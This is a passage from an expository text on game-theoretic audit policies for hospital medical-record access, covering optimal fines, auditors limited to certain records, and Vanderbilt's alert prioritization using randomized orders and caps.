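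The hospital can prevent this by moving some audits from A to B, but it then catches fewer violations on A and still does slightly worse than with no fine. The table shows the best schedule for several fines, assuming that each unit of fine lowers the hospital's payoff by 0.1 and that the employee breaks ties in the hospital's favour.

| Fine | Audit probabilities (A, B, C) | Employee's choice | Hospital's payoff before the cost of the fine | Hospital's payoff |
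|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.167, 0 | A | −9 | −9 |
| 4 | 0.318, 0.182, 0 | A | −9.14 | −9.54 |
| 5.49 | 0.314, 0.186, 0 | C | −2 | −2.55 |
| 10 | 0.289, 0.180, 0.031 | C | −1.97 | −2.97 |
| 18.45 | 0.260, 0.174, 0.066 | none | 0 | −1.85 |

Fines help here at two levels, 5.49 and 18.45. At 5.49, half an audit is just enough to make A and B worth no more to the employee than the unaudited neighbour's record, so the hospital can steer the employee to the least damaging violation. At 18.45, the violation stops. A fine between these levels costs more than the lower one and achieves almost nothing extra.

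Deterrence is best for the hospital when *a*, its loss per unit of fine, is below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and about 1.3, the hospital does best by steering the employee to the neighbour's record, and above that by setting no fine. A hospital that worries more about its working climate may therefore rationally tolerate snooping on the neighbour, whose losses count in the calculation only as far as they also harm the hospital.

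### Why standard methods fail

For a fixed *x*, each program is linear. When *x* is also unknown, the constraints contain products of *x* and the audit probabilities, and the set of permitted solutions is no longer convex, so a mixture of two permitted solutions may not be permitted. Standard solvers can then stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

A binary search over *x*, which repeatedly halves the range of possible fines, requires the hospital's payoff to rise to a single peak and then fall. But the payoff in the table above peaks at 0, 5.49 and 18.45. Even a single program can have several peaks. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* gives an example with seven targets in which the payoff rises and falls repeatedly as *x* grows, although the attacker chooses the same target throughout.

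Another approach is to try many evenly spaced values of *x* and keep the best. The error is then at least *a* times the spacing, so a larger *a* requires a finer grid to guarantee the same accuracy. If the inputs have *K* binary digits, *a* can be as large as 2 to the power *K*, and the number of grid points can grow exponentially with *K*. The grid is therefore not an efficient method in general, but this growth matters little for a hospital that estimates its costs to one or two digits.

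### Solving the problem case by case

Blocki and colleagues avoid the difficulty by proving that, in the optimal solution to the program where the employee chooses A, every other record is either exactly as attractive to the employee as A or never audited. This holds unless the best fine is zero or the hospital always audits A. If the hospital audited B more than was needed to make it no more attractive than A, it could move the extra audits to A and catch more of the violations it expects.

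As in the ORIGAMI method, the records that receive no audits are the ones that would tempt the employee least if unaudited. After sorting the records by *R*, the auditor only has to choose the cutoff between audited and unaudited records, which leaves fewer than *n* cases for *n* records.

Within a case, the ties determine everything except *x*. If the employee chooses A, B ties with it and C gets no audits, then A and B share half an audit and the equations give

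*c* = (*x* + 24) / (4*x* + 72)

for A. This is 0.333 when *x* is 0 and 0.318 when *x* is 4, as in the table. The hospital's payoff is −12 + 9*c* − *ax*, which falls steadily as *x* rises, so the best fine in this case is 0.

With more records, the formula becomes a ratio of two longer polynomials, and the payoff may rise and fall. The auditor finds the points where the payoff's slope is zero, which are the roots of a polynomial of degree less than 2*n*. The best fine is either one of those roots or a point where the case ends, for example because another record needs audits or the fine reaches its maximum. The fine of 5.49 is such an end point, and its exact value is √132 − 6, the positive root of *x*² + 12*x* − 96 = 0.

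That number is irrational, so it can't be written out in full, and the general guarantee is for an approximation. For any error ε the auditor picks, the method finds a payoff within ε of the best possible one. The time for each candidate record grows at most in proportion to *n*⁵*K* + *n*⁴ log(1/ε). Computer scientists call such a method a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Halving the permitted error adds a fixed amount of work, but doubling the number of records can multiply the time by about 32. If the exact answer is a fraction, an extended version of the method finds it, with a time bound that grows as *n*¹³.

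All of this is proved for any payoffs that fit the model. Earlier work on audits with penalties was narrower. In 2008, for example, Xia Zhao and Eric Johnson studied a "break the glass" policy, which lets staff override an access restriction in an emergency but face an audit afterwards, and they solved it by hand for particular payoff functions.

### Auditors who can check only some records

The 2013 model has one auditor who can check anything. In practice, a manager may review only the people who report to them, and a finance specialist may not be qualified to judge access to medical records. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* extends the model to several auditors, each of whom can check one target per period, chosen from a permitted list.

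A policy can then be described by a matrix with a row for each auditor and a column for each record. Each entry is the probability that the auditor checks the record. No row or column may add up to more than 1, and forbidden pairs get zero. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that any such matrix can be turned into a lottery over actual assignments, in which each auditor checks at most one record and no two auditors check the same one.

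The matrix gets large, with up to 20,000 entries for 100 auditors and 200 records. But, as in the basic game, only each record's total audit probability matters, so the method drops the matrix and puts limits on the totals instead. Suppose a privacy officer can check records A and B, a ward manager can check only C, and each does one audit per period. The probabilities for A and B can then add up to at most 1, so probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for A, B and C are impossible, even though they add up to the two audits available. In general, for any group of auditors, the combined audit probability of the records that only members of the group can check can't exceed the number of auditors in the group.

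These limits are obviously necessary. The proof that they are also sufficient uses Hall's theorem, which states that a set of records can each have a different auditor if and only if every subset of those records has at least as many eligible auditors as records. The audit probabilities that satisfy the limits form a many-sided shape, and at each of its corners every record has an audit probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the records with probability 1 at some corner could not all have different auditors, then by Hall's theorem some subset of them would have too few eligible auditors, which would violate the limits. Every corner is therefore a workable assignment. Every other point is a mixture of corners, so a lottery over assignments can produce it.

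The number of constraints can become very large. If 20 auditors share access to two records and each can also check two records that no one else can, going through every group of auditors produces more than 92,000 constraints. The method therefore merges records that the same auditors can check, and considers only sets of records linked by overlapping teams of auditors. In a strict hierarchy, where each employee has one manager, the teams don't overlap and each manager needs only one constraint. The same is true when finance and privacy auditors have separate lists, or when the hospital sorts its records into a few types, such as celebrities and ordinary patients. The number of constraints also stays manageable when only a few groups of records have complicated overlaps. In all these settings, the approximation guarantee from the single-auditor game still holds.

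The experiments measure computing time on games with random payoffs and groups of auditors with separate lists. For the audit games, the program used the grid approach with 200 values of *x*, not the root-finding method.

| Game | Targets | Auditors or guards | Minutes with the matrix | Minutes with limits on totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit game | 100 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Audit game | 200 | 100 | 234 | 81 |
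| Security game without a punishment choice | 3,000 | 500 | 8,500 (extrapolated) | 28 |
| Security game without a punishment choice | 5,000 | 1,000 | 110,000 (extrapolated) | 119 |

The audit games ran up to about three times faster. The security games ran more than 100 times faster, but that figure relies on extrapolating from matrix runs that stopped after 12 hours. Sinha's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Audit Games*, reports a speedup of up to five times for realistic audit problems. None of these figures measures whether the resulting schedules reduce snooping.

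Speed is still a limitation. Solving for two hundred records took more than an hour on a desktop computer in the mid-2010s, while ORIGAMI could handle a million targets. But ORIGAMI does not set the punishment or account for restricted auditors.

### Different punishments for different records

Hospitals usually punish selling a record more severely than glancing at one, so *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* covers a separate punishment for each target as well as a single punishment for every violation. Each separate punishment lowers the hospital's utility.

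In each program, the best punishment on the record the employee is expected to choose is zero. A fine there would cost the hospital money and make the record less attractive, so the hospital would have to shift audits away from it to keep the employee from choosing another. To steer the employee to the neighbour's record, the hospital could set fines of 7.31 for the celebrity's record, 3.31 for the former spouse's and none for the neighbour's. If a unit of fine costs the same on every record, this is the cheapest combination that works with half an audit.

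Publishing that policy would look strange, because it would tell staff that looking up a neighbour carries no extra penalty and is never audited. Any sanction that HIPAA requires also has to be included in the payoff *P* before the hospital chooses its fines. If the hospital instead aims for full deterrence, the employee is expected to choose the dummy record, and the hospital can attach fines to all three real records.

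Separate fines make the computation harder, because a grid over all of them would have far too many points. The method uses a grid only for the audit probability of the expected target. For each value on that grid, the remaining problem is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that is somewhat more general than a linear program and that standard software can solve.

*Designing the Game to Play* lets the defender change the attacker's gains as well as the penalties. A network administrator, for example, can make a server look less valuable. The paper also replaces the loss *a·x*, which grows with the level of punishment, with a limit on the total amount of change. It does so because an organisation may set its penalties once and then face many attacks, which makes the loss per unit of punishment hard to estimate. If the limit is small and every unit of change counts equally toward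 it, there is an optimal solution that alters at most two targets, the one the attacker will choose and one other, so a hospital might not need to rewrite its whole disciplinary code.

According to the same work, fines come in steps, since a wildlife ranger can't charge a poacher a third of 100 dollars. Hospital sanctions come in even larger steps. A hospital that chooses between a warning, a suspension and dismissal has only three values of *x* to try, and for each one it solves a set of ordinary linear programs, which removes the hard part of the 2013 problem.

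### Where the assumptions matter

Blocki and colleagues treat the punishment as fixed and certain, because punishment has to be a consistent policy. Their basic model leaves out the cost of punishing someone, such as finding a replacement for a dismissed nurse. The later work adds a cost that the hospital pays only when it punishes someone, and the algorithms still work. This cost never arises under full deterrence, so including it makes deterrence look better than steering.

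The hospital also has to know what the employee gains and loses. Suppose it sets the fine at 18.45 and audits A with probability 0.26, expecting an employee who gains 10 from the celebrity's record. If the employee gains 11 instead, opening the record is worth 0.74, so the employee opens it. At a cost of 0.1 per unit of fine, the hospital's payoff is then −11.50 rather than −1.85. That is worse than having no fine. A fine of 19.8 with a slightly different schedule would have deterred this employee too, at an extra cost of about 0.14. Errors in *a* matter much less, because near the points where the best fine jumps, the alternatives have almost the same payoff.

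The model assumes that auditing a violation always proves it was one, but a privacy officer who looks at an access may be unable to tell whether the nurse had a good reason for it. If auditors can confirm only half of the violations they examine, the hospital needs twice as many audits, so full deterrence with a fine of 4 takes 1.68 audits per period instead of 0.84. Heavier fines could make up for this, but auditors can also find an innocent employee guilty by mistake, and a larger fine makes that mistake more harmful to the employee. The cost *a·x* includes fear in general, but it doesn't depend on how often auditors are wrong.

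The games also have one attacker who chooses one target. Blocki and colleagues list an attacker with several targets as an open extension that raises difficult algorithmic questions. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) describes both audit-game papers as tuning punishment for a single agent, and points out that computing the best commitment in Stackelberg games is already hard with two followers. A single punishment level for a whole hospital has to deter both a nurse who fears dismissal and a consultant about to retire, but the model includes only one employee. Sinha's thesis also covers an employee who may do anything at all, and gives an audit rule that keeps the hospital's regret low.

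### An earlier model of how hospitals audit

The 2013 game simplifies an earlier one by Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2012), who tried to explain in *Audit Mechanisms for Provable Risk Management and Accountable Data Governance* how much hospitals actually audit and punish. They modelled a repeated game between the hospital and each employee, with one round per audit cycle. Software ranks the accesses by how suspicious they look, and the hospital inspects the top share of them. The hospital publicly commits to that share and to a punishment per violation, and afterwards shows an audit trail to prove it kept that commitment.

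This employee is nearly rational. They do whatever benefits them most in 97 per cent of cases and make a mistake, such as losing a laptop full of records, in the other 3 per cent. If outsiders discover violations that the hospital missed, the hospital punishes the employee for those too, unlike in the 2013 game.

An employee who gains *I* from each violation is deterred if

punishment × (share found by the hospital + share found only by outsiders) ≥ *I*.

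With the main parameter values, *I* is $6 and the maximum punishment is $10 per violation. The ranking software finds somewhat more violations than random selection would. If outsiders discover half of what the hospital misses, inspecting about 14 per cent of accesses is enough at the maximum punishment. If outsiders discover nothing, the hospital has to inspect about 48 per cent.

The $10 ceiling comes from the employee's salary. Staff who fear heavy losses for honest mistakes will take another job, which limits the punishment a hospital can threaten. With that ceiling, no inspection rate can deter an employee who could sell a record for $50, a figure Blocki and colleagues take from reports on medical identity theft.

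They prove that the employee never gains by departing from the predicted behaviour, and that the hospital can gain only a limited amount by departing from its own. With their numbers, that limit is $200 per cycle, compared with $2,100 for inspecting all 40 of the employee's accesses at the maximum punishment. They deliberately allowed a possible gain for the hospital but not for the employee, because an employee tempted by a small gain could cause a large loss.

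The model predicts that a hospital will inspect less and punish more as inspections become more expensive. If an inspection costs $10, the hospital inspects everything and sets the punishment at $6.50 per violation. At $50 it inspects half and raises the punishment to $8, and at $70 it inspects a fifth and imposes the full $10. Better ranking software also leads to more inspection, because each inspection finds more. As supporting evidence, Blocki and colleagues cite a vendor's case study claiming that automated auditing saved Stanford's hospitals $4 million, but the study was about billing, not privacy.

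Two of the predictions concern who gets punished. Staff who are expensive to suspend, such as doctors, should face lighter punishments than nurses. Staff who can't be deterred should face none, because punishing them harms the hospital without changing their behaviour, although the hospital should dismiss them if the damage they do exceeds their value. Blocki and colleagues support the prediction about doctors and nurses with figures from Vermont in 2011. The state's licensing office investigated 53 allegations that nurses had diverted drugs and disciplined 20 of them, while the medical board took action against 11 doctors for various offences and revoked one licence. This is weak support because the offences were different, the figures don't show how many doctors faced allegations, and the decisions came from state regulators, who don't bear a hospital's cost of replacing a doctor.

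The model also predicts that hospitals will audit more if outsiders become more likely to discover violations or if those discoveries become more expensive for the hospital. A hospital that expects little harm from outside discovery may not audit at all. Raising the cost of all violations equally is less effective. In the model, the hospital keeps inspecting 20 per cent of accesses as that cost rises from $26 to $3,900 per violation. Breach notification laws have roughly this effect, because hospitals must notify patients regardless of who finds the breach. Blocki and colleagues therefore favour external audits with fines. They cite a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 55 per cent of respondents said that the threat of federal HIPAA audits had affected their privacy and security programmes. They say they lack the data to tell whether notification laws are less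 effective than external audits, because nobody had measured the costs of internally and externally discovered breaches separately.

These comparisons check the model against facts that were already available. Blocki and colleagues took some parameters, such as the average cost of a breach, from industry surveys. For others, including the 3 per cent error rate and the $6 gain, they chose values that seemed moderate. The model also leaves out colluding employees and violations discovered in a later audit cycle.

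Its most useful result for patients comes from an example with a budget of $2,500, enough for 50 inspections. An employee opens 40 celebrity records and 400 ordinary ones. Each access discovered from outside costs the hospital $4,500 if the record is a celebrity's and $90 otherwise. A hospital that maximises its own payoff inspects 26 of the celebrity accesses and none of the ordinary ones, because the 24 inspections left in the budget would be too few to deter the employee.

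Blocki and colleagues then add an accountability rule that an outside auditor could check. The hospital must use sufficiently good ranking software, inspect at least a tenth of each type of access and set a punishment of at least $1. Under this rule, with the same budget as before, it inspects 8 celebrity accesses and 40 ordinary ones and sets a punishment of $2 for each violation on an ordinary record. The employee no longer gains from opening ordinary records.

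## Vanderbilt's medical records: which alerts to investigate first

The accountability example has only two kinds of access, celebrity and ordinary, and the hospital knows in advance how many of each to expect. Privacy officers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville deal with many more kinds, in numbers that change every day. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff open records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, and that monitoring software flags more than 30,000 of these accesses. The officers need a rule for which flags to investigate first.

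### How a database raises an alert

An alert is a log entry that matches a rule, and entries that match the same rule form an alert type. The log holds little more than the time, the employee, the patient and the action, so the software has to look up everything else in other tables. At Vanderbilt, researchers joined the log to staff records and raised an alert when the employee and the patient shared a surname or address, worked in the same department or lived close to each other. Any of these matches suggests that the employee may know the patient personally. Access to a celebrity's record can also raise an alert. In 2018 Vanderbilt announced a pop-up warning for those records, and *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used that warning as the starting point for a different model.

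Most accesses have an ordinary reason, and the hospital's database often contains it. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, wrote queries that look for such reasons. A query starts from the patient in the log entry, finds an appointment for that patient, and checks whether the doctor is the employee who opened the record. If the appointment was with somebody else, the access stays unexplained.

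They tested the idea on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Four handwritten explanations covered 90 per cent of the log: the patient had an appointment with the user, a visit with the user, or a document written by the user, or the user had opened the patient's record before. The last of these accounted for most of that coverage. The other three explained only 11 per cent of first accesses, where a user opens a patient's record for the first time. Hospitals book appointments under the doctor's name, but nurses and other colleagues open the record too.

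To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred who works with whom from the log itself. They linked users who had opened the same patients' records, giving more weight to records that few people had opened, and used a clustering program to sort the users into 33 groups. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. A nurse's access then counts as explained if the patient has an appointment with a doctor in the nurse's group. With groups built from the first six days of the log, the explanations covered more than 94 per cent of accesses on the seventh day.

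An explanation can also clear an access that it shouldn't. Fabbri and LeFevre tested for this by mixing in an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. More than 90 per cent of the first accesses that their group-based queries explained were real. But snoopers don't pick patients at random. A nurse who looks up a colleague treated on their own ward could pass as a member of the care team. Similarly, the repeat-access query clears a second look at a record even if the first was illegitimate.

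If the 94 per cent rate held all week, about 270,000 Michigan accesses would still have no explanation, far too many to read. Vanderbilt's rules sort accesses like these by type. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, 2017) ran five weekdays of Vanderbilt logs from 2016 through an explanation-based system with six alert types and got 863,989 alerts from 8.48 million accesses. About one access in ten raised an alert, compared with roughly one in sixty in the later figures. The 2016 rules included department tags such as paediatrics, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

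One access can also match several rules. An employee who opens a spouse's record may trigger both the surname rule and the address rule. Yan and colleagues made each combination that occurs its own type, so that every access raises at most one alert. This gave seven types, which together average about 420 alerts a day after repeat accesses on the same day are removed.

### An order and a set of caps

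Alert types resemble the targets of the earlier audit games, but Laszka and colleagues point out two differences. The auditor may investigate only some of the alerts of a type, and nobody knows in advance how many alerts a type will have. A fixed number of audits for surname alerts could therefore cover all of them one day and a quarter of them the next.

In principle, an auditor could decide separately for every possible combination of counts. There are too many combinations even to write such a policy down, so Yan and colleagues restrict the auditor to something that an office could follow. It has two parts:

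- **An order.** The auditor works through the alert types in sequence until the budget runs out. The order is random, and the auditor chooses the probability of each possible order.
- **Caps.** Each type has a maximum budget, which stays the same whatever order comes up.

Laszka and colleagues had used random orders without caps, so the auditor finished one type of alert before starting the next. They also advise investigating the alerts within a type in random order, because otherwise an attacker could time a violation so that its alert would be at the end of the queue.

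Given an order, a set of caps and the day's counts, the number of audits follows mechanically. The auditor subtracts what the earlier types used from the total budget. The number of alerts investigated in type *t* is then the smallest of three numbers: what the remaining budget allows, what the cap allows, and how many alerts there are. Dividing by the count gives the chance that any one alert of that type is investigated, and averaging over the possible counts gives the audit probability:

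*p*ₜ ≈ average of (alerts of type *t* investigated / alerts of type *t* raised).

The result is approximate because it ignores the extra alert that the violation itself raises, but one more hardly matters among 183 surname alerts. The auditor estimates the distribution of alert counts from old logs.

An employee doesn't choose an alert type directly. They choose a patient, and the match between the two determines which alert goes off. If a violation is worth *R* undetected, costs *K* to carry out and brings a penalty *F* when an audit catches it, the employee's expected payoff is

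(1 − *p*)*R* − *pF* − *K*.

This is the formula from the three-record game with a cost added. Yan and colleagues make the game zero-sum, so the auditor looks for the order probabilities and caps that minimize the employees' total payoff when each employee plays a best response.

### A day with four audits

Suppose a privacy office receives two types of alert and can investigate four alerts a day. The neighbour rule raises four alerts every day. The surname rule raises two on a quiet day and eight on a busy one, and half of all days are busy. One employee is tempted by a relative's record, worth 10 to them, and by a neighbour's record, worth 15. The employee loses 10 if caught and loses nothing from the violation itself. For simplicity, the example leaves out the alert that the employee's violation adds.

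Under one policy, the office starts with surname alerts but investigates at most two. On a quiet day it checks both surname alerts, and on a busy day two out of eight, so the average audit probability is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Two audits remain for the four neighbour alerts, which gives each an audit probability of 0.5. If the office starts with neighbour alerts instead, it checks all four and never reaches the surname alerts.

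If the office starts with surname alerts 80 per cent of the time, the audit probability is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for the relative's record and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the neighbour's. The employee's expected gain is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 from the relative's record and 15 − 0.6 × 25 = 0 from the neighbour's, so no violation is worthwhile.

| Policy | Audit probability, relative | Audit probability, neighbour | Employee's best payoff |
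|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour alerts always first | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Surname alerts always first, no cap | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Surname alerts always first, cap of 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Best random order, no cap | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Random order (80/20), cap of 2 on surname alerts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Putting neighbour alerts first fails because the employee moves to a record that the office never checks, just as the employee did when the office audited only the celebrity's record.

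The cap helps because each audit does less good on a busy day. A third or fourth audit among eight surname alerts raises the chance of catching a given one by an eighth, while the same audit among four neighbour alerts raises it by a quarter. Without a cap, the office uses all its audits on surname alerts on the days when auditing them does the least good.

The 80/20 policy works only if employees cannot tell whether the day is busy. On a busy day, the audit probability for the relative's record drops to 0.2, and an employee who knows it is busy expects to gain 6. Yan and colleagues assume that employees choose before the counts are known, but ward staff may have a fair idea of which weekdays are busy.

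### Does the employee see the order that was drawn?

Yan and colleagues state the auditor's problem in two ways, which differ on whether the employee in effect sees the drawn order before acting. In their stated objective, the employee does, picking the best patient separately for each order, and the auditor then averages the results. In the linear program they solve, the employee picks one patient against the average over all orders, as someone would who knew the probability of each order but not which one was drawn.

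In the example, the employee gains nothing under the 80/20 policy if the draw is secret. If they can see the draw, they open the neighbour's record on days when surname alerts come first, gaining 2.5, and the relative's record on other days, gaining 10, for an average of 4. The office would then do better to always start with surname alerts, which would reduce its loss to 2.5.

In general, if the employee sees the order, randomizing it can't reduce the auditor's loss. For a given set of caps, that loss is a weighted average of the losses from each single order, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Random orders would be useless under the stated objective, so the linear program must be what Yan and colleagues intend. They write in the shorter conference version that violators observe the policy "completely", which has to mean that violators see the probabilities and the caps.

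A hospital can easily meet this condition because it audits after the event and can draw the order once the day is over. By then it also knows the day's counts and could use them to choose which alerts to audit. In the example, an office that checked two alerts of each type on quiet days and only neighbour alerts on busy ones would reach audit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 with the same four audits. The neighbour's record would then be worth −3.75 to the employee instead of 0. Orders and caps keep the policy simpler, but in this example they deter the employee less.

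### Why the best caps are hard to find

For two alert types, trying every cap by hand is quick. But Yan and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even when the auditor has only one permitted order, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with the problem's size.

The proof converts the knapsack problem, which is known to be hard, into an audit problem. In the knapsack problem, a hiker wants the most valuable selection of items that stays under a weight limit. Each item becomes an alert type that raises exactly one alert a day. The item's weight becomes the time needed to investigate that alert, and the weight limit becomes the audit budget. An item worth 7 is represented by seven employees, who each gain 1 from a violation of that type if nobody checks it, and nothing from any other violation. For each type left unchecked, the auditor loses one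 unit per employee who gains from it, so the best set of types to check is also the most valuable set of items the hiker can carry. A fast method for setting caps would therefore also solve the knapsack problem quickly.

If the values are very large, creating that many employees takes too long for the translation to count as efficient. Replacing the seven employees with one who gains 7 fixes this, and the rest of the argument needs no changes.

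Laszka and colleagues had already found a second source of difficulty. Their model has no caps, but one attack can raise several types of alert, and the auditor catches it by investigating any of them. Choosing which types to investigate first then amounts to covering every possible attack with as few types as possible, another standard NP-hard problem.

Yan and colleagues split the task in two. With the caps fixed, they can find the best order probabilities by solving a linear program, but it has a variable for every order. There are 24 orders for four alert types, 5,040 for seven and more than 3.6 million for ten. An optimal policy uses only a few of them, so the method, called column generation, starts with a single random order and solves the linear program for that order alone. The solution gives each possible violation a weight that shows how much the auditor would gain by catching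 it more often. The method uses these weights to build a new order, adding at each step the alert type that helps most, and solves the linear program again with the new order included. It stops when the new order brings no improvement.

The program builds each order greedily, so it can miss a useful order and stop early. When Laszka and colleagues tested it on random games, the loss stayed close to the optimum, and with seven alert types the average running time fell from over nine minutes to under 17 seconds.

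The caps need a separate search. It starts with caps so high that they almost never bind, then cuts each one in turn by a fixed step, say 20 per cent, and solves the linear program each time. If any cut reduces the auditor's loss, the search keeps the best one and starts again from there. If none does, it tries deeper cuts, then cuts to two caps at once, then three, and stops when cutting all of them doesn't help. In the worst case, the work needed to find one improvement doubles with every additional alert type.

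To see how much this loses, Yan and colleagues made up a game small enough to solve by brute force, with five employees, eight files and four alert types, each averaging four to six alerts a day. At a budget of ten audits, the optimal policy caps every type at three alerts and uses four of the 24 possible orders, all starting with type 1 or type 4. With steps of 20 per cent, the combined method came within 1 per cent of the optimal loss on average across ten budgets. It tested an average of 121 sets of caps, about 2.5 per cent of the number a full search requires. Steps of 50 per cent needed only 47 tests, but the resulting loss was about 10 per cent from the optimum.

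That is good evidence for a game with four types. The same check is infeasible with seven types because it requires brute force, so it is unknown how close the hospital policies are to optimal.

### The test on hospital logs

For the hospital test, Yan and colleagues used Vanderbilt's logs from 28 consecutive workdays in 2017, which recorded 48.6 million accesses. They removed the almost 80 per cent that were repeats, where the same employee had already opened the same record that day. They randomly chose 50 employees and 50 patients from those who appeared in at least one alert. Any of these employees could open any of these patients' records, which makes 2,500 possible violations.

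The alert counts are real, but the payoffs are assumptions. A caught employee receives a penalty of 15, a violation and an audit each cost 1, and the gain from an undetected violation, *R*, depends on the alert type. The last column shows the audit probability at which an employee's expected payoff from a violation falls to zero, which is (*R* − 1) / (*R* + 15).

| Alert type | Average alerts per day | Standard deviation | Employee's gain | Audit probability that deters |
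|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname | 183 | 46 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Same department | 32 | 23 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Neighbours (within half a mile) | 114 | 80 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Same surname and address | 15 | 15 | 24 | 0.59 |
| Same surname, neighbours | 24 | 11 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Same address, neighbours | 20 | 11 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Same surname and address, neighbours | 32 | 17 | 27 | 0.62 |

Yan and colleagues tried budgets from 10 to 100 audits a day. The auditor's loss fell steadily and reached zero at about 90, where none of the 50 employees gains from a violation. Ninety audits cover a little over a fifth of the alerts of these types.

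The figure of 90 probably doesn't carry over to the whole hospital. If somebody on the staff could trigger each of the seven types, and every day brought the average counts, full deterrence would take about 181 audits a day by the table's figures. Varying counts reduce that number, as in the example with four audits, but probably not by half. It seems more likely that 90 was enough because the 50 sampled employees could trigger only some of the types with the 50 sampled patients. Ninety audits are also a fifth of the alerts studied but only 0.3 per cent of the 30,000 or so that Vanderbilt's software raises daily.

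They compared their policy with three simpler ones:

- **Most harmful type first.** The auditor ranks the types by the employee's gain, which is also the auditor's loss, and investigates as many as possible of each before moving on. This did very badly, for the same reason as putting neighbour alerts first in the small example. Employees can predict which types the auditor won't reach.
- **Random order.** The auditor uses the caps from the game but picks the order by pure chance, roughly as an office does when it responds to whichever patient happens to complain. This lost much more than the game's policy except at a budget of 20. There, the caps were 7, 11 and 8 for three types and zero for the others, so almost everything fitted into the budget whatever the order.
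- **Random caps.** The auditor picks caps by chance and then computes the best order probabilities for them. This was usually the best of the three, though still clearly worse than the full method.

The ranking suggests the order probabilities contribute more than the caps, since the best order with arbitrary caps tends to beat good caps with an arbitrary order. The simplest policy, picking 90 alerts a day at random, isn't among the three. It would give every alert a 21 per cent chance of an audit, below the deterrence level for all seven types.

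As in the airport simulations, all four policies face simulated attackers who respond as the model assumes, so the comparison can't test the model itself.

### The same method on credit applications

Yan and colleagues repeated the exercise on a public set of 1,000 German credit applications. The auditor is a bank that can review some cards for fraud after approving them. The alert types combine features of the applicant with the stated purpose of the credit. One type covers unskilled applicants with money in a checking account who want to finance an appliance.

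The alerts fell into five types, averaging from 5 to 370 alerts each, and one type, applicants with no checking account, made up three quarters of the total. Each of a hundred randomly chosen applicants could pick one of eight purposes instead of a patient. The assumed gains ran from 14 to 20, and the penalty was 20. As the budget rose from 10 to 250, the auditor's loss fell to zero. The baselines ranked as before, with random caps performing best and investigating the most harmful alerts first performing very poorly.

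The deterrence arithmetic fits the second dataset better. At average counts, all five types together need about 200 audits, within the range where the loss disappeared, and counts vary much less than at Vanderbilt. Otherwise, the dataset adds little independent support beyond showing that the method runs on different data without changes. It contains ratings of applicants' risk, so nobody can check whether the policy would have caught real frauds, and the people in it never faced an audit policy.

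### What the assumptions leave out

The model's most consequential assumption is that payoffs are opposed, so the hospital loses exactly what the employee gains. Snooping in a former spouse's record therefore counts as minor if the employee gets little out of it, however much it harms the patient. The model also gives the hospital a payoff of 15 for every employee it catches, although in practice the hospital must still notify the patient. Yan and colleagues concede that an auditor probably cares more about the damage from successful violations than about what they cost the violator. Announcing a policy brings no advantage in a game with opposed payoffs, as with Dresher's arms inspector, so the tests can't show what a hospital would gain by publishing one.

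The tests also treat every sampled employee as certain to consider a violation. Yan and colleagues call this probability artificially high and use it to make the differences easier to see. The model has a separate probability for each employee, and if these are all equal, lowering them together shrinks the loss without changing the best policy. The probabilities would matter if the hospital had reason to think that some staff were more likely to snoop than others. The model also requires a list of all the potential violators.

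The payoffs matter more. Yan and colleagues set them by hand and write that this doesn't affect the comparison between policies, but their conclusion says it's unclear how sensitive the result is to the parameters. If employees mind the penalty half as much as assumed, 7.5 instead of 15, the audits needed to deter violations of all seven types at average alert counts rise from about 181 to 244 a day. Yan and colleagues suggest that experts could supply the values, but an expert would have to measure a nurse's gain from reading a neighbour's record in the same units as the prospect of dismissal.

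An extended journal version appeared in 2019. In the doctoral dissertation *Game Theoretic Approaches for Intelligent Auditing* (2022), Yan describes the earlier models as resting on "strong assumptions" and adds attackers who have different goals and choose imperfectly.

The hospital test uses alert counts from real logs, but the violations are hypothetical, and nobody at Vanderbilt announced a new audit policy to staff and observed their response. The zero at 90 audits therefore means that employees in the model would stay away from the records.

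## Warning users that their access may be audited

In the audit games described so far, the employee decides once whether to open a record, and nothing more happens until an auditor reads the log. Many hospitals also step in at the moment of the request, with a "break the glass" screen. At Texas Children's, anyone who tries to open a protected record must document a reason before the software grants access. The hospital often protects the records of its own employees this way. Vanderbilt's pop-up on the records of celebrities and other public figures also asks for a justification. The user knows that the hospital logs the access and may audit it, and can go ahead or withdraw.

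Vanderbilt University Medical Center tells staff that these pop-ups automatically trigger a detailed audit, which checks whether the employee had a clinical or service relationship with the patient. A hospital can do this while the pop-ups cover few records. If it also warned everyone who shares a surname with the patient, it would soon issue far more warnings than it could audit, and it would have to decide how often to warn and how often to audit. The game-theoretic solution is to warn several times as often as it audits.

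### Revealing part of the truth to an attacker

The idea of warning users comes from work on guards. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) showed that a defender can gain by telling an attacker something about where its guards are.

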